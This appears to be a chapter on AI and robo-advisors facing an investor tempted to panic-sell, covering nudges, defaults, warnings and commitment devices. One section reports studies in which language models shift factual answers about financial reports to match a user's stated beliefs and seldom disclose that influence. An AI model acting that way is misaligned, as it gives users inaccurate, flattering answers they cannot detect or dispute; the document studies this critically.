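The simulation's design limits what it can show about Ana. It assumes that people follow the advice exactly, year after year, which real people often don't. Each request also started a new conversation with no record of earlier advice, and the respondents didn't write their requests during a crash. The good results therefore come from a model answering mostly ordinary questions about saving and investing. They are strong evidence that asking the model is better than having no plan, but much weaker evidence about what it would tell Ana at midnight.

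### When the advice follows one answer

An advisor can also go along with users by relying too heavily on what they say about themselves. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) created 1,000 imaginary clients and asked four OpenAI models to build each one a portfolio from the same 20 investments. They varied the clients' age, income, savings, time horizon and stated risk tolerance almost independently, to see which of these affected the models' choices.

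They then trained simpler statistical models to predict the portfolios from the client's details, and calculated each detail's share of the predictive weight. To measure how far a decision depended on just a few details, they squared the shares and added them up:

concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

The score is 1 if one detail has all the weight, and 1/k if k details have equal weight. GPT-4o's stock recommendations scored 0.78. A single detail with 88% of the weight would by itself produce a score of 0.77. In most of the models, stated risk tolerance had 57% to 88% of the weight, while income hardly mattered. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, used a wider range of details.

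Risk tolerance should probably count for a lot when an advisor decides how much to put in stocks, so a high score isn't wrong in itself. But a model that relies mainly on stated tolerance would have moved the Italian bank clients into safer investments after the financial crisis, whether or not their new caution would last. If Ana tells it tonight that she can't bear any risk, it will probably recommend very few stocks, even though her age, income and retirement date haven't changed. The recommendation would look like personal advice but would mostly reflect her fear.

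Letting the models search the web produced better diversified portfolios, but it also led the three GPT-5.4 versions to give different clients more similar portfolios.

A user's preferences can even change a model's answers to factual questions. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the AI company Writer, tested eight models on questions with known answers about companies' financial reports. In one test, the user rejected the model's answer and suggested a wrong one. In another, the prompt contained invented details about the user's beliefs and past behaviour that favoured a wrong answer.

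GPT-5.2 answered 87% of one set of questions correctly whether or not the user contradicted it, but 49% with the personal details added. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 89% to 69% under contradiction and to 55% with the personal details, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 83% to 71% and 24% respectively. Neutral background information had little effect, so the extra text alone didn't cause the drops. On a second, harder set, Claude Opus 4.5 did as well with the personal details as without them, but most other models again did worse.

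The models also seldom disclosed that the user's preferences had influenced them, doing so less than half the time on the first set of questions. If an assistant presents a cautious estimate as fact, without telling Ana that it chose the estimate because she dislikes risk, she has no way of knowing there is a choice to dispute.

This matters more as assistants store information about their users. A saved note that Ana hates losing money is useful when the assistant suggests a portfolio, but it shouldn't affect what the assistant tells her about a fund's fees or past returns. Zhao and colleagues had a second model remove such details from the prompt before the first one answered. This raised GPT-5.2's score from 49% to 67%, still well below its original score. An assistant also needs some of those details to give financial advice, so a developer would have to remove them for questions about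 facts and keep them for questions about what suits the user.

### Better answers and better results

A good reply doesn't necessarily lead to a good decision. *SHIJIANBENCH* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure the quality of both replies and decisions by having AI advisors talk to simulated investors in a market that followed real Chinese fund prices from February 2021 to January 2026. Each investor was a group of language models. One focused on avoiding losses, another on making gains and a third on what other people were doing, while a fourth weighed their proposals and chose whether to trade, wait or ask for advice.

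The researchers used records from 7,199 people to adjust the simulation until its investors held similar levels of risk to real ones and reacted similarly when prices rose or fell. They then ran the same simulated investors through the same market with different advisors. One gave only neutral information. Another followed fixed rules that took account of the investor's profile and limited their risk.

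| Advisor | Investment results and risk control | Quality of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral information | 60.99 | 15.37 |
| Fixed personal rules | 64.85 | 56.28 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 64.09 | 80.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.08 | 76.69 |
| GPT-5 | 64.10 | 68.17 |
| Fin-R1, a finance model | 58.66 | 51.04 |

Another language model judged the advice for accuracy and how well it suited the investor, and it rated the three general-purpose models far above the fixed rules. But investors advised by those models scored slightly lower than those advised by the rules. The finance model's investors did worse than those who received only neutral information. Gong and colleagues rank DeepSeek V4 first overall, but their ranking includes the quality of the writing. An investor who cares only about results would have no reason to prefer DeepSeek V4 to the rules.

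The simulation has a serious weakness for this purpose, because the researchers matched its investors to how real people traded as prices moved, not to how they respond to advice. The scores can't rule out that a frightened person might ignore a rule but listen to a patient explanation, or that she might use a long conversation to talk herself into selling.

The fixed rules do have one clear advantage in Ana's case. Like a robo-advisor's, they don't change with how upset she sounds. A developer could use rules like these to calculate how much risk suits her and have the language model explain the result, answer her objections and ask what has changed. If she still wanted to sell, the assistant could help her without changing the risk calculation to agree with her.

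## Nudges and warnings

If a firm doesn't want to block Ana's sale or simply carry it out, it can change how its software presents the choice. Robo-advisors have done this for years, and researchers have tested several versions. Most of the tests involved people who weren't paying attention or didn't know what to do. Ana is paying attention and has made up her mind, so a method that worked on them may not work on her.

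### What a nudge is

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein gave the standard definition in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge is any feature of the way a choice is presented that predictably changes what people do, without forbidding any option or significantly changing their financial incentives. It must also take little effort or money to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, but banning cake is not, because a ban removes an option.

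They call the use of nudges for people's own good "libertarian paternalism". It is libertarian because people can still choose whatever they like, and paternalist because someone steers them towards what they would themselves judge better. Dworkin's definition of paternalism requires interference with liberty or autonomy. A nudge takes no option away, but it can still interfere with Ana's autonomy if it bypasses her judgment, as critics say many nudges do.

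### Reasons and reflexes

The best-known version of this objection comes from the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010). Many nudges work only because people decide badly. A default, which is what happens if a person does nothing, works partly because people are slow to change things. Hausman and Welch argue that a person steered this way loses some control over her own deliberation, even though she keeps all her options. Her choice partly reflects the designer's tactics. They don't object to giving her facts and arguments, because she still weighs those herself.

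Suppose an assistant tells Ana, "You are $20,000 below your old balance. Selling now would lock in that loss." This draws her attention back to $100,000, and prospect theory predicts that measuring from there will make her more willing to hold on. But the $20,000 is gone whether she sells or not. The message relies on the same habit that leads people to keep a failing company's shares for six years. The assistant could give her a reason instead by saying, "If you sell, you avoid any further fall and miss any recovery, and nobody knows which will come first."

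Sunstein replied in *The Ethics of Nudging* (2015) and other work that nobody can avoid influencing choices. For example, a sale form has to open with some amount in the box, even if it is zero. He also pointed out that many nudges, such as reminders and fee disclosures, help people reason. People also have limited attention and may be glad to leave some choices to a default.

The first reply shows that Ana's form must have some starting point, but it doesn't justify choosing one for its effect on her. An assistant can also just ask how much she wants to sell. The second reply is stronger, but it justifies only nudges that inform. Hausman and Welch could accept all of these and still object to other nudges.

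In a 2015 study, George Loewenstein and others told people that a default might influence their answers on a hypothetical form about end-of-life care, and the default still influenced them. This suggests that designers can be open about a nudge without making it ineffective, but also that knowing about a nudge doesn't give people much power to resist it.

### Four designs for the same sale

The table shows four things a firm could do when Ana tries to sell. The tax figures assume that she holds her funds in an ordinary taxable account, paid $45,000 for stock funds now worth $60,000, and owes 15% on the gain.

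| Design | What Ana sees | Can she tell how it steers her? | How easily can she refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax estimate | "Selling all your stock funds would realise a gain of about $15,000. Estimated tax: $2,250." | Yes | One tap |
| Default amount | "Amount to sell: $30,000. Tap to change." | Only if she asks why the box says $30,000 | She types another number |
| Red warning | "WARNING: investors who sell after a fall often miss the recovery." | She sees the warning but may not notice what the colour does | One tap |
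| Hidden sell button | Nothing. "Sell" is three menus down, under "Account services" | No | She has to search, and may give up |

The tax estimate passes both tests because it is a fact about her sale and would have the same effect if the firm explained why it was there.

The default amount is easy to refuse but less transparent. The firm could fix that by adding, "We have suggested half because this would roughly halve your risk and keep you invested." Ana could then notice the suggestion and decide whether she agrees with it.

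The red warning is one-sided because it mentions missed recoveries but not the people who sold early in 2008 and avoided a further fall. Its colour may also backfire. William Bazley, Henrik Cronqvist and Milica Mormann found in *Visual Finance* (2021) that showing people losses in red made them less willing to take risks. The effect was absent in colour-blind people and weaker in China, where red stands for prosperity. The researchers tested the colour of financial figures, not warnings, but black text would probably be better for a frightened investor.

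The hidden button is an example of what Thaler calls sludge. It doesn't meet his and Sunstein's definition of a nudge, because getting around it takes real effort. It is also a poor way to separate panic sellers from people with good reason to sell, since a determined panic seller will find the button, while someone who has just lost her job and is new to the app may not.

### What defaults do

*On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) reports the strongest trial of robo-advice, which compared advice that people had to carry out themselves with advice that took effect unless they objected. The trial gave 742 people in Britain £50 each to invest, with one decision a week for ten weeks. One option was like cash but lost 10% every week. Two others each had a one-in-three chance of paying 2.8 times the stake and otherwise lost 90% of it.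 These two never paid off in the same week, so holding equal amounts of both reduced the risk. A fourth option, added in week seven, looked attractive, but a mixture of the other three beat it whatever happened. At the end, 100 people picked at random received the value of their portfolios.

Before the ten weeks began, the researchers randomly assigned people to invest alone, to see a recommendation from software each week, or to have the software carry it out unless they overrode it. Everyone then chose among five gambles, which measured their tolerance for risk. People in the two software groups already knew that this choice would shape their advice.

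| | No advice | Advice only | Advice by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| People holding only cash in the last week | 38.65% | 25.21% | 0.41% |
| Rebalancing that improved the portfolio, share of weeks | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| Money in the inferior fourth option | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Average expected loss from poor choices, out of £50 | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |

For the last row, the researchers worked out the guaranteed sum that would be as good for each person as their chosen portfolio, given their tolerance for risk. They subtracted it from the equivalent sum for the best possible portfolio to get the loss. Advice alone removed almost half of the loss, and the default removed about three-quarters.

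The first row is weaker evidence of a cure for panic selling than it seems. From week four, the software told the most cautious people to keep 93% of their money in cash. If they moved the last 7%, they counted as having left the market, although little had changed. Cash was also an unusually bad choice in this game because it lost 10% a week, while real cash loses a few percent a year to inflation.

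The calculation also treats a single choice among gambles, made before the ten weeks began, as each person's true tolerance for risk. If someone lost money in week five and sensibly decided that she disliked risk more than she had thought, her new caution counted as a mistake. The trial therefore can't show whether such caution is a mistake, which is the question in Ana's case.

When every risky option had lost money the week before, people in the default group who logged in moved further from the recommendation. The advice-only group showed no clear change. A default appears to do less for people who log in after being frightened by losses.

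Ana's robo-advisor might show her this message tonight: "We will move $4,000 from your bonds into stock funds tomorrow, as your plan requires, unless you change this." If she had gone to bed without looking, the trade would have gone through. But she has opened the app to sell, and a default has little effect on someone who is already acting.

The firm could do more for Ana after the sale. About three in ten panic sales in Elkind and colleagues' data were not followed by a return to the market by the end of the study, and inertia may be part of the reason. So the firm could let her sell and tell her, "We will move your money back into your planned funds in six equal monthly steps, starting in three months. You can cancel this now or at any time." If she then did nothing, she would return to her old plan. None of these trials tested such a default, and it would be wrong for Ana if she sold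 because 80% in stocks was too much for her. The cancel button should be as easy to see as the offer.

### Alerts

Bianchi and Brière (2024), in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, studied people investing their own savings through plans that a French asset manager ran for employers. The firm had added a robo-advisor to the plans, which proposed a portfolio and later emailed clients whenever their holdings drifted too far from it. Clients could correct the drift with a click or ignore the email.

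The email to Ana would read something like this: "The market fall has left you with 75% in stocks, below the 80% in your plan. Log in to review a move of $4,000 from bonds into stock funds."

The researchers followed 14,635 people who took up the service and compared them with a sample of people who completed its questionnaire but declined to join. They used the formula behind the alerts to work out when the second group would have received one. Receiving an alert made people about 29 percentage points more likely to rebalance that month and brought their share of stocks roughly four points closer to the target. The average gap from the target at the time of an alert was 6.2 points.

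But the alerts worked much less well when prices were falling. Clients rebalanced after 48% of alerts in ordinary times and 22.5% in the bear markets of late 2018 and early 2020. Those who did rebalance in a bear market were as likely as in ordinary times to follow the software's suggestions. The others mostly did nothing, which for Ana would be much better than selling everything. In TSE's *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025), Bianchi says the service's educational benefits may be fragile in such periods, "when disciplined rebalancing matters most".

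Bianchi and Brière's estimates give little support for letting the software rebalance without asking, because the average gain would have been tiny. Their paper gives it as 0.025% a year in one place and 0.054% in another, which is between $20 and $43 on Ana's $80,000. The effect also varied widely. Automatic trades would have added 2.9 percentage points a year or more for one client in 20 and subtracted at least 8.7 points for one in 100. Both bear markets were also short. In a longer one, clients who ignored the alerts might have been better off for years than those who rebalanced.

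The study was not a randomized trial, so people who accepted the robo-advisor may differ from those who looked and declined, though the two groups behaved similarly before the alerts arrived. Brière works for Amundi, the asset manager that supplied the data. French employees usually can't withdraw money from these plans for at least five years, so most clients who wanted to cash out and close their accounts couldn't. They could still move their money into a money market fund.

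### Tools that help people sell

Some robo-advice makes people more willing to sell shares that have fallen. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) studied a tool that a large Indian broker introduced in 2015. The tool examined a client's shares, suggested a better-balanced mix and let the client make all the trades with one click.

In the month after clients first used it, they showed less of the disposition effect. The gap between the proportion of gains and the proportion of losses that they cashed in shrank by about 0.6 percentage points. Odean's American investors had a gap of five points. Clients also became slightly less likely to chase rising shares. In the five trading days before a purchase, the share had risen on 0.03 fewer days on average. The researchers could detect changes this small because they studied several thousand clients, but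 few clients would notice them.

Comparing clients before and after they adopt a tool can't show that the tool caused the change, since people may try it just when they have decided to invest more carefully. D'Acunto and colleagues therefore compared clients who answered the broker's call promoting the tool and then used it with clients who missed the call, and found somewhat larger improvements. This helps, but the clients who answered and used the tool still selected themselves. Clients also paid more in trading fees after adopting the tool, and those who already held many different shares traded more without earning more.

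Back, Morana and Spann (2023), in *When do robo-advisors make us better investors?*, ran an experiment on the same habit with 195 people in a German laboratory. Participants traded six imaginary assets over ten rounds. Each asset had a fixed chance of rising, unknown to the participants, so the one with the highest price was the most likely to be good. Half the participants could ask a chatbot for advice, and it always recommended buying that asset and selling the rest.

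Players without Charles sold 14% of their losing holdings when they had the chance, and players with him sold 23%. The disposition effect went from 0.06 to −0.07, where zero means that people sell winners and losers equally readily. Players' average pay rose from €7.39 to €7.57.

Selling losers was correct in this game because the researchers designed it so that a falling price was a sign of a bad asset. A fall in the whole stock market is much weaker evidence about the next 20 years. An advisor that had learned Charles's lesson would tell Ana to sell the funds that have fallen and buy what has gone up. That is poor advice if she is panicking, and worse if she is looking at a soaring cryptocurrency.

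A second experiment, with 407 people, has a more useful lesson for chat assistants. Some players got Charles, with his name, picture and small talk, and others got a plain button marked "Recommendation". Players with Charles asked for advice 3.14 times on average, while those with the button pressed it 5.51 times. Almost 30% of the Charles group never asked for advice, compared with 12.5% of the button group. Back and colleagues think asking a human-like advisor for help feels more like admitting incompetence. The extra work of typing a question could also explain the difference, but the researchers doubt this because of how many other messages players sent Charles.

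When the advice appeared automatically, the difference between the two designs disappeared. People have since become far more used to chatbots, so the gap may be smaller now. Still, an assistant that gives its view of a large sale only on request will miss some people who could benefit from hearing it. The assistant can tell Ana once, without being asked, what selling might cost her.

### Explaining the recommendation

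*Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) tested whether people follow advice more often when they understand it. The participants were clients opening real accounts at a leading French robo-advisor. Everyone filled in a questionnaire and received a recommended level of risk. A random half also saw a chart of the factors behind the recommendation, including the time horizon, attitude to risk and financial means typical of people given that level.

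The chart made no measurable difference. Clients accepted the recommendation for 54.63% of the 4,645 accounts without it and 55.26% with it. A trial of this size could have missed an improvement of two or three percentage points, but would probably have detected a five-point improvement. Device and experience mattered more than the chart, as people on phones and first-time users were more likely to accept, perhaps because they explored less.

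The result is less discouraging than it sounds, because the chart described a typical person with the client's score and so couldn't tell clients much about themselves. Ana's version would amount to "We recommend 80% in stocks. People with this profile usually invest for a long time and can accept large losses." She already knows that, and she now doubts the part about accepting large losses. The trial didn't test an explanation of what a particular choice would cost, such as "Moving half your stock funds into bonds would lower your expected return by about $900 in the first year." It also didn't test anyone during a market fall.

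Another reason to explain a recommendation is to help clients understand it, even if they then reject it. Of the clients who departed from the software's advice, 1,645 wanted more risk than it suggested and 448 wanted less.

### Letting people choose their own funds

A nudge can also come years before a market crash. *Nudging against panic selling* (Zokaei Ashtiani, Rieger and Stutz, 2021) suggests letting investors pick some of their own funds, on the theory that people value what they have put together themselves, known as the IKEA effect.

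In one study, 219 students in Germany imagined investing part of €10,000 in shares for 30 years. One group chose at least four of eight world regions to invest in. The other received a worldwide portfolio from an imaginary bank adviser. Both groups then learned that their shares had fallen 20% after a year. The students who had chosen their regions were significantly less likely to sell.

The idea is plausible, but this experiment gives it little support. The instructions told only the second group to imagine that they knew little about investing, and people playing a novice may sell more readily regardless of who picked their funds. The students were also investing imaginary money, and they had to say whether they would increase or decrease their shares, with no option to leave them alone, which is what most advisers would recommend.

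Ana would see a reminder: "You chose these four regions yourself in 2024 because you expected them to grow over 20 years." The reminder is true, and she can dismiss it. It helps her if it brings back reasons that still hold. But if it sways her only because she made the choice herself, it relies on the same attachment that keeps people in bad investments, and Hausman and Welch's objection fully applies.

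### Robo-advisor clients in a crash

In the spring of 2020, many robo-advisor clients faced a situation close to Ana's. *Good old lockdown* (Boulu-Reshef and Jones) examined deposits and withdrawals at the leading French robo-advisor and tracked 15,191 clients in detail. As markets crashed in March, withdrawals across the whole firm nearly doubled from the month before, but only to 141. Clients also made 3,785 deposits that month on top of their regular monthly ones.

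Extra deposits exceeded withdrawals by a smaller ratio in value than in number, because the average withdrawal was about €17,800 and the average extra deposit about €2,700. Clients withdrew roughly €2.5 million and deposited an extra €10.2 million. Even so, most clients clearly didn't withdraw their money.

The software can't be given the credit, because there is no comparison group of similar people without a robo-advisor. The French government was protecting many people's incomes, and a lockdown left them with less to spend money on. The clients were also young and fairly well off, with an average age of about 34 when they joined. Above all, the figures leave out clients who switched to a safer portfolio without withdrawing anything. Ana could sell all her stock funds that way and not appear among the 141.

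### How many people a message moves

Even successful nudges usually change few decisions. In one of the largest trials, a White House team emailed members of the American armed forces who had not joined their retirement savings plan. Shlomo Benartzi and others, including Thaler and Sunstein, describe the results in *Should Governments Invest More in Nudging?* (2017). The trial covered about 800,000 people and compared nine versions of the email with no email. After a month, 1.1% of those who received no email had joined, compared with 1.6% to 2.1% of those who received one.

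The best email nearly doubled the rate, but about 98 people in 100 still made no change, and the email altered the decision of roughly one. That is an excellent return for a message that costs almost nothing to send, but it gives any particular person very weak protection.

In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos collected 126 trials by two American nudge units, covering 23 million people. The average nudge raised the targeted behaviour by 1.4 percentage points. In trials published in academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the difference to journals' preference for striking results, which may also have inflated the effects reported in some of the robo-advisor studies.

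In the earlier example, 3,090 of a firm's million customers sell in panic in a single month. If a warning stops one seller in 100, it prevents about 31 of those sales. But if the firm emails the warning to everyone, it also reaches the other 996,910 customers, most of whom weren't going to sell and some of whom hadn't noticed the fall. If the email frightens just one in 10,000 of them into selling, it causes about 100 sales and does more harm than good. The rates of one in 100 and one in 10,000 are guesses, but they show that frightening a very small share of customers can outweigh the benefit of a warning.

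The American robo-advisor Betterment followed this reasoning during market falls, showing reassuring messages to clients who logged in instead of emailing everybody. Someone who logs in during a crash is probably worried already, while an email about staying calm alerts everyone else to a reason for worry. It also prompts them to check their balance, and people who dislike losses find shares less attractive the more often they look. The advisor that Ana has just opened at midnight doesn't have this problem, because she has already checked her balance.

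### Tax previews

Betterment also shows clients an estimate of the tax they would owe before they confirm a sale or a change of portfolio. The company has reported that many clients drop the change once they see the estimate. This is plausible, since a tax bill is more immediate and certain than a missed recovery. But the report comes from the company itself, which earns fees on the money clients keep there. Judging the preview's effect would require knowing what similar clients did without it, and whether those who backed out sold a week later.

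A tax estimate has an advantage over most warnings because it depends on the client's own sale and can count for or against selling. In the example above, Ana would owe $2,250. If she held her funds in a retirement account and left the cash there, the estimate would be zero. If she had paid $70,000 for the stock funds now worth $60,000, it would read: "Selling would realise a loss of about $10,000. You can set this against other gains and up to $3,000 of other income a year. You generally lose this benefit for now if you buy the same fund back within 30 days."

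That message gives her a reason to sell. A firm that shows the preview only when she would owe tax is using it to keep her invested. The firm has to show all three versions if it wants to inform her.

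## Commitments made in advance

Ana gets nudges and warnings when she already wants to sell. She could also have decided in a calmer month how such an order should be handled. Suppose that last year she told the firm holding her account to wait 72 hours before carrying out any order to sell more than half her investments. Tonight she places such an order and tells the firm to cancel the wait.

Her rule is a commitment device, an arrangement a person enters voluntarily that restricts or penalises their own later choices. The best-known example comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast. He tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release, and when he does beg, they tighten the ropes.

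In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster described self-binding as acting now to make a particular later choice more likely. He thought this required changing something in the outside world, so a resolution wasn't enough. By this standard, Ana could bind herself with an instruction her broker will enforce, but not with a diary note saying "don't panic".

The economist Thomas Schelling, who called the subject self-command, gave a harder example, in which a pregnant woman asks her doctor to withhold anaesthetic during the birth even if she demands it, and later does demand it. Schelling didn't think the doctor could always follow the earlier request. He also pointed out that the law won't enforce a promise to oneself, because the person owed a promise can always release the person who made it, and here they are the same person.

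Under Dworkin's definition, an act is paternalistic only if the other person hasn't consented to it. Ulysses ordered his crew to keep him tied up, so they are serving him when they do. Ana also consented to her wait, but she is now withdrawing that consent. A patient can stop a treatment halfway through, but a saver who locked money into a one-year deposit usually can't demand it back early on the same terms. The firm is providing a service by holding Ana to her rule only if the rule is more like the deposit than the treatment.

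### Why people bind themselves

Economists often explain commitment devices by present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to whatever happens right now. A standard formula adds up outcomes like this:

value today = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is how good today's outcome is, u₁ is how good the next period's is, and so on. The number δ represents ordinary patience and discounts each further period by the same proportion. For a present-biased person, β is below 1, which reduces the weight of every outcome after today.

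Suppose Ana's β is 0.7 and, for simplicity, her δ is 1. If she saves part of her pay, she loses 100 points of enjoyment on payday and gains 130 in retirement. A month ahead, both the loss and the gain are in the future, so saving scores 0.7 × (130 − 100) = +21 and she plans to do it. On payday the loss is immediate, so saving scores 0.7 × 130 − 100 = −9 and she spends the money, although she has learned nothing new.

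A spending penalty of more than 9 points would keep her to the plan, but whether she picks one that large depends on how well she knows herself.

| What Ana thinks her β is | Score she expects for saving on payday | Penalty she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +30 | None | Spends |
| 0.75 | −2.5 | 3 | Spends and pays 3 |
| 0.7 (correct) | −9 | 10 | Saves |

Someone who only partly understands her weakness does worst, because she pays for a commitment that doesn't work.

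The same calculation can describe a panic sale. Suppose an investor who weights future points by 0.7 gains 100 points of relief tonight by selling but loses 130 points of retirement income. Selling tonight scores 100 − 0.7 × 130 = +9, so she sells. If she has to wait three days to sell, the relief is also in the future, and the score is 0.7 × (100 − 130) = −21. The wait can therefore change her mind even if she is just as frightened.

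This works only if she decides tonight whether to sell on the third day. If the firm asks her to confirm on the third day, selling will again bring immediate relief. But if the sale goes ahead automatically, the firm will also sell for people who have calmed down and forgotten to cancel.

Ana may have become less willing to take risks, as the Italian bank clients did, rather than being impatient because of present bias. If so, the wait may be holding her to a plan that no longer suits her.

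### Trials with savers

Most of the evidence on financial commitment devices concerns saving. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to survey 1,777 current or former clients. They offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that locked deposits until a date or savings target the client had chosen. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, so the lock was the only reason to choose it. About 28% of those offered the account opened one.

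After a year, average savings had risen by 411 pesos more in the group assigned to get the offer than in the control group. The difference was only about $8, but that was 81% of what clients had held before. Even so, half of those who opened an account never paid in again, and only six of the 62 who had locked their money until they reached a target amount reached it within the year.

Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed a much gentler commitment, in which employees agree to put part of their future pay rises into their pension. Their take-home pay never falls, and they can leave at any time. *Save More Tomorrow* reports that at the first company to try it, 78% of those offered the plan joined, and 80% of the joiners were still in it after four pay rises. Members' saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay in 40 months. The company didn't assign people to the plan at random, so some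 of the increase may reflect who joined. Because members are free to leave, the plan probably works more through inertia than by binding them.

People sometimes put more money into a savings account when it is harder to withdraw early. In the first experiment in Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2020), *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits to a Commitment Savings*, 495 American adults divided $50, $100 or $500 between an account that allowed withdrawals at any time and one locked until a date they chose. When both accounts paid 22% a year, people put 39% of the money in the locked account if the early withdrawal penalty was 10%, 45% if it was 20%, and 56% if they couldn't withdraw early at all. The difference between 39% and 45% could be due to chance.

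When the locked account paid 23%, participants put about 60% of the money in it, however strict the lock was. Beshears and colleagues infer that some people want the lock and others just want the interest. A firm that offered Ana a bonus for accepting a 72-hour wait would therefore sign up many people who did not want to be held to it. The participants were also dividing money they had just been given, which is easier to lock away than one's own savings.

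### Commitments that people break

In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) let people choose their own penalty. Her study took place in poor areas near two branches of another Philippine bank. People who signed up promised to make regular deposits towards a goal, such as school fees, and named a sum that would go to charity if they fell three deposits behind. Of the 423 people who received the offer, 114 accepted.

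The offer raised average savings by 429 pesos, about three times the effect of a locked account with no deposit schedule. Yet 63 of the 114 people broke the plan and paid the penalty, which for most was about a day's wage. Of those 63, 35 stopped right after the opening deposit, which suggests that bad luck was not the cause, since it should have spread the failures over the months.

John thinks many customers chose a penalty too small to work, as Ana does when she picks 3 points. Four in five chose the lowest penalty allowed. Among people who showed present bias in the survey, those who admitted to strong temptation were less likely to sign up, though the groups are small, so this comparison is suggestive at best. The 51 customers who kept to the plan seem to have valued it, since two-thirds of them signed up provisionally for a second round.

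Signing up is also weak evidence that someone wants to be bound. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered people contracts about gym visits in an experiment with 1,248 participants. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often, though they can't have needed both. Some may have misunderstood the contracts, or agreed because someone asked. When the researchers made people more aware of their own inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell.

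Take-up of commitments is usually low. People who overrate their self-control see no need for one, and people who know themselves well may judge that the penalty on offer is too weak to stop them. Others want to keep their options open. In John's survey, 45% of people reported at least one emergency within six months, such as an illness, a lost job or flood damage. Locking up money is risky for people in that position, whatever their self-control.

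### Trials with traders

Ana has already saved her money, and her problem is how much risk to take with it. Two sets of trading experiments are closer to her case, but both mainly concern people who hold losing investments too long.

In *The Causal Effect of Stop-Loss and Take-Gain Orders on the Disposition Effect*, Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy (2017) had 72 people in a German laboratory trade six imaginary assets over about 30 rounds. One group could only buy and sell by hand. Another could set prices at which the computer would sell automatically. A third set the same kind of prices, but when an asset reached one, the computer only reminded them of their plan.

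| Group | Losing holdings sold | Winning holdings sold | Disposition effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 5.9% | 14.1% | 0.082 |
| Automatic sale | 25.2% | 14.6% | −0.106 |
| Reminder | 5.0% | 13.8% | 0.088 |

Reminders had no measurable effect, while automatic sales eliminated the average tendency to sell winners and keep losers. Fischbacher and colleagues conclude that people needed to commit to a loss before it happened. The commitment was fairly loose, though, since participants could change their limits in any round and immediately buy back an asset at the price the computer had sold it for. They mostly let the sales stand, so part of the effect may come from not having to sell manually.

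This device would have worked against Ana. If she had set an automatic sale at 20% below her starting value, the computer would have sold her stock funds before she opened the app.

In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025) studied a broker that required its roughly 190,000 traders to set two exit prices for every purchase, one above the purchase price and one below. On average, traders initially planned to sell sooner after a loss than after a gain, but they did the reverse, moving the lower limit further down as prices fell and selling early when prices rose. Present bias doesn't explain this pattern well. Heimer and colleagues think people start betting because they overweight the small chance of a long winning run, and that after a loss they gamble to get back to even.

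In a follow-up experiment, 149 people set limits on a series of coin-toss bets. When they were free to ignore the limits, 81% of those who reached one kept betting. Yet people were as willing to start betting with limits they could ignore as with binding ones. Heimer and colleagues call this an "illusion of commitment". If Ana agreed to hold 80% in stocks because she thought a wait would protect her, a wait she can cancel with one tap could leave her worse off than no wait at all.

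Plans made in advance can contain the same bias as decisions made on the day. *Retail Investors' Disposition Effect and Order Choices* (De Winne, Palan and Luong, 2026) found that investors who place advance orders to sell a losing share are more likely to ask for at least what they paid. Such an order will not execute while the price keeps falling.

None of these experiments tested a waiting period on frightened people who wanted to sell everything. But they suggest that a commitment needs to take effect without a new decision, and that a commitment that people can drop at will may achieve very little.

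### Which Ana has authority?

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in a few years and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he knows his ideals may fade, he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as someone else, but in middle age he does ask her to revoke the document.

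Many readers feel that his wife is still bound. Parfit explains that she made the promise to the young man, and that the middle-aged man may have too little in common with him to release her from it.

Ana can't say this about herself, because she has the same memories, job and retirement date tonight as she did when she set up the wait last year. The nobleman's promise also protects the peasants, who lose the land if his wife gives in, while the money in Ana's account is for her.

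*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the ordinary rule about promises to AI agents. Only the person owed the promise, or someone authorised by that person or the operator, may cancel it. If the advisor owes the wait to Ana, she can end it immediately by asking.

The case for siding with Ana's earlier self needs a basis other than identity. One argument is that her calm judgment represents more of her life, since she was calm before the panic and will probably be calm again next week. Psychiatrists use the term "Ulysses contract" for a similar arrangement, in which a person with bipolar disorder agrees while well to treatment they expect to refuse when ill. Under that arrangement, however, clinicians judge whether the illness has returned and whether the patient can still decide, whereas Ana is frightened but can still explain what she is doing.

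Heimer and colleagues offer some experimental support for trusting earlier plans. After one round of betting, they asked 160 people for the most they were willing to win or lose in total. When asked this way, people's choices after a loss resembled the plans others had made beforehand, which suggests that those plans reflected what people wanted. But these people's lives hadn't changed between the first bet and the second, whereas Ana has lost $20,000 since she made her rule. The plans that Heimer and colleagues defend were also mostly to stop after losses, so trusting an earlier plan isn't always a reason to stay invested.

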